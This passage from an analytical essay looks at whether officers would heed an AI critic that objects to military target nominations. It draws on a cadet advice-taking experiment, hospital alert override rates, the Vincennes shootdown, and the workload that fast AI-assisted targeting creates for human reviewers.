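In the paper's main comparison, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. The summary table gives higher figures, 14% and 23%. The advice was correct only half the time, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of the trials. If cadets switched only when the adviser disagreed, they kept their answer in roughly 72% to 87% of those trials, depending on which figure is right.

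That resembles the override rates in hospitals, but some of the cadets' resistance was probably good judgment. Half of the advice was wrong, and they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds.

The cadets were influenced more by whether the adviser was described as extensively tested than by whether it was an AI or a human. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, compared with 6.5% for the AI and 6.1% for the human. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it did not predict accuracy in this experiment, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

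The result may still help explain why doctors in Leuven and Shanghai listened to pharmacists more than to software. If future officers treat human and machine advice alike, the doctors may have listened mainly because the pharmacists were more accurate, and officers could listen to an accurate critic in the same way. A legal adviser could also screen the critic's objections and pass on only the serious ones, as pharmacists do.

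However, cadets identifying aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit are in a very different situation from commanders in a war. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues give this as an example of what can go wrong under stress, and say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian but the crew rejected that information.

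The officer may find an objection harder to accept because it comes when they already believe the target is genuine. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as highly relevant when people use AI to support decisions. A CNA study of more than 2,000 cases also lists cognitive bias and false assumptions among four general types of failure behind civilian harm (CNA news release, 2024). Such biases are a reason to want a critic, but they may also lead people to ignore it.

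### Fewer decisions, but less time

A critic of target nominations seems to have one advantage over prescribing alerts, because armed forces approve far fewer attacks than hospitals approve prescriptions. A commander who saw one objection a week could give it proper attention. Air traffic controllers, who also face very high stakes, kept responding to genuine alerts even though many other alerts were false.

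AI is making that advantage less certain. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, reportedly gave commanders in the Iran war information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. It helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that such targeting could move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

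The software also leaves fewer people to check objections. When the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it earlier, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If officers submitted 5,000 nominations, 1% of them faulty, the critic in the worked example would raise 535 objections, 40 of them right. Each of the 20 people would have about 27 objections to check, which would take more than 13 hours at half an hour per objection.

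That would be manageable over a month but not in a day. Low numbers alone would not guarantee attention, as Bryant's study of doctors showed. An officer may also have to request new surveillance and wait for it, unlike a controller with a radar screen.

Formal review could give someone the time and the duty to consider a critic's objections. Lewis and Ilachinski stress that international humanitarian law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, so an officer who dismissed a credible warning would be accountable for that decision. But they note that urgent attacks often lack the planning and formal approval that deliberate ones receive. The critic would therefore have the least support when haste makes mistakes more likely.

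With a more accurate critic, the danger would be that officers rely on it too much rather than ignore it. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more overreliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the example with 200 nominations, 1% of them faulty, the critic would be right 99.8% of the times it stayed silent. Officers might come to treat its silence as clearance to attack, even when it was silent only because its data were as old as theirs.
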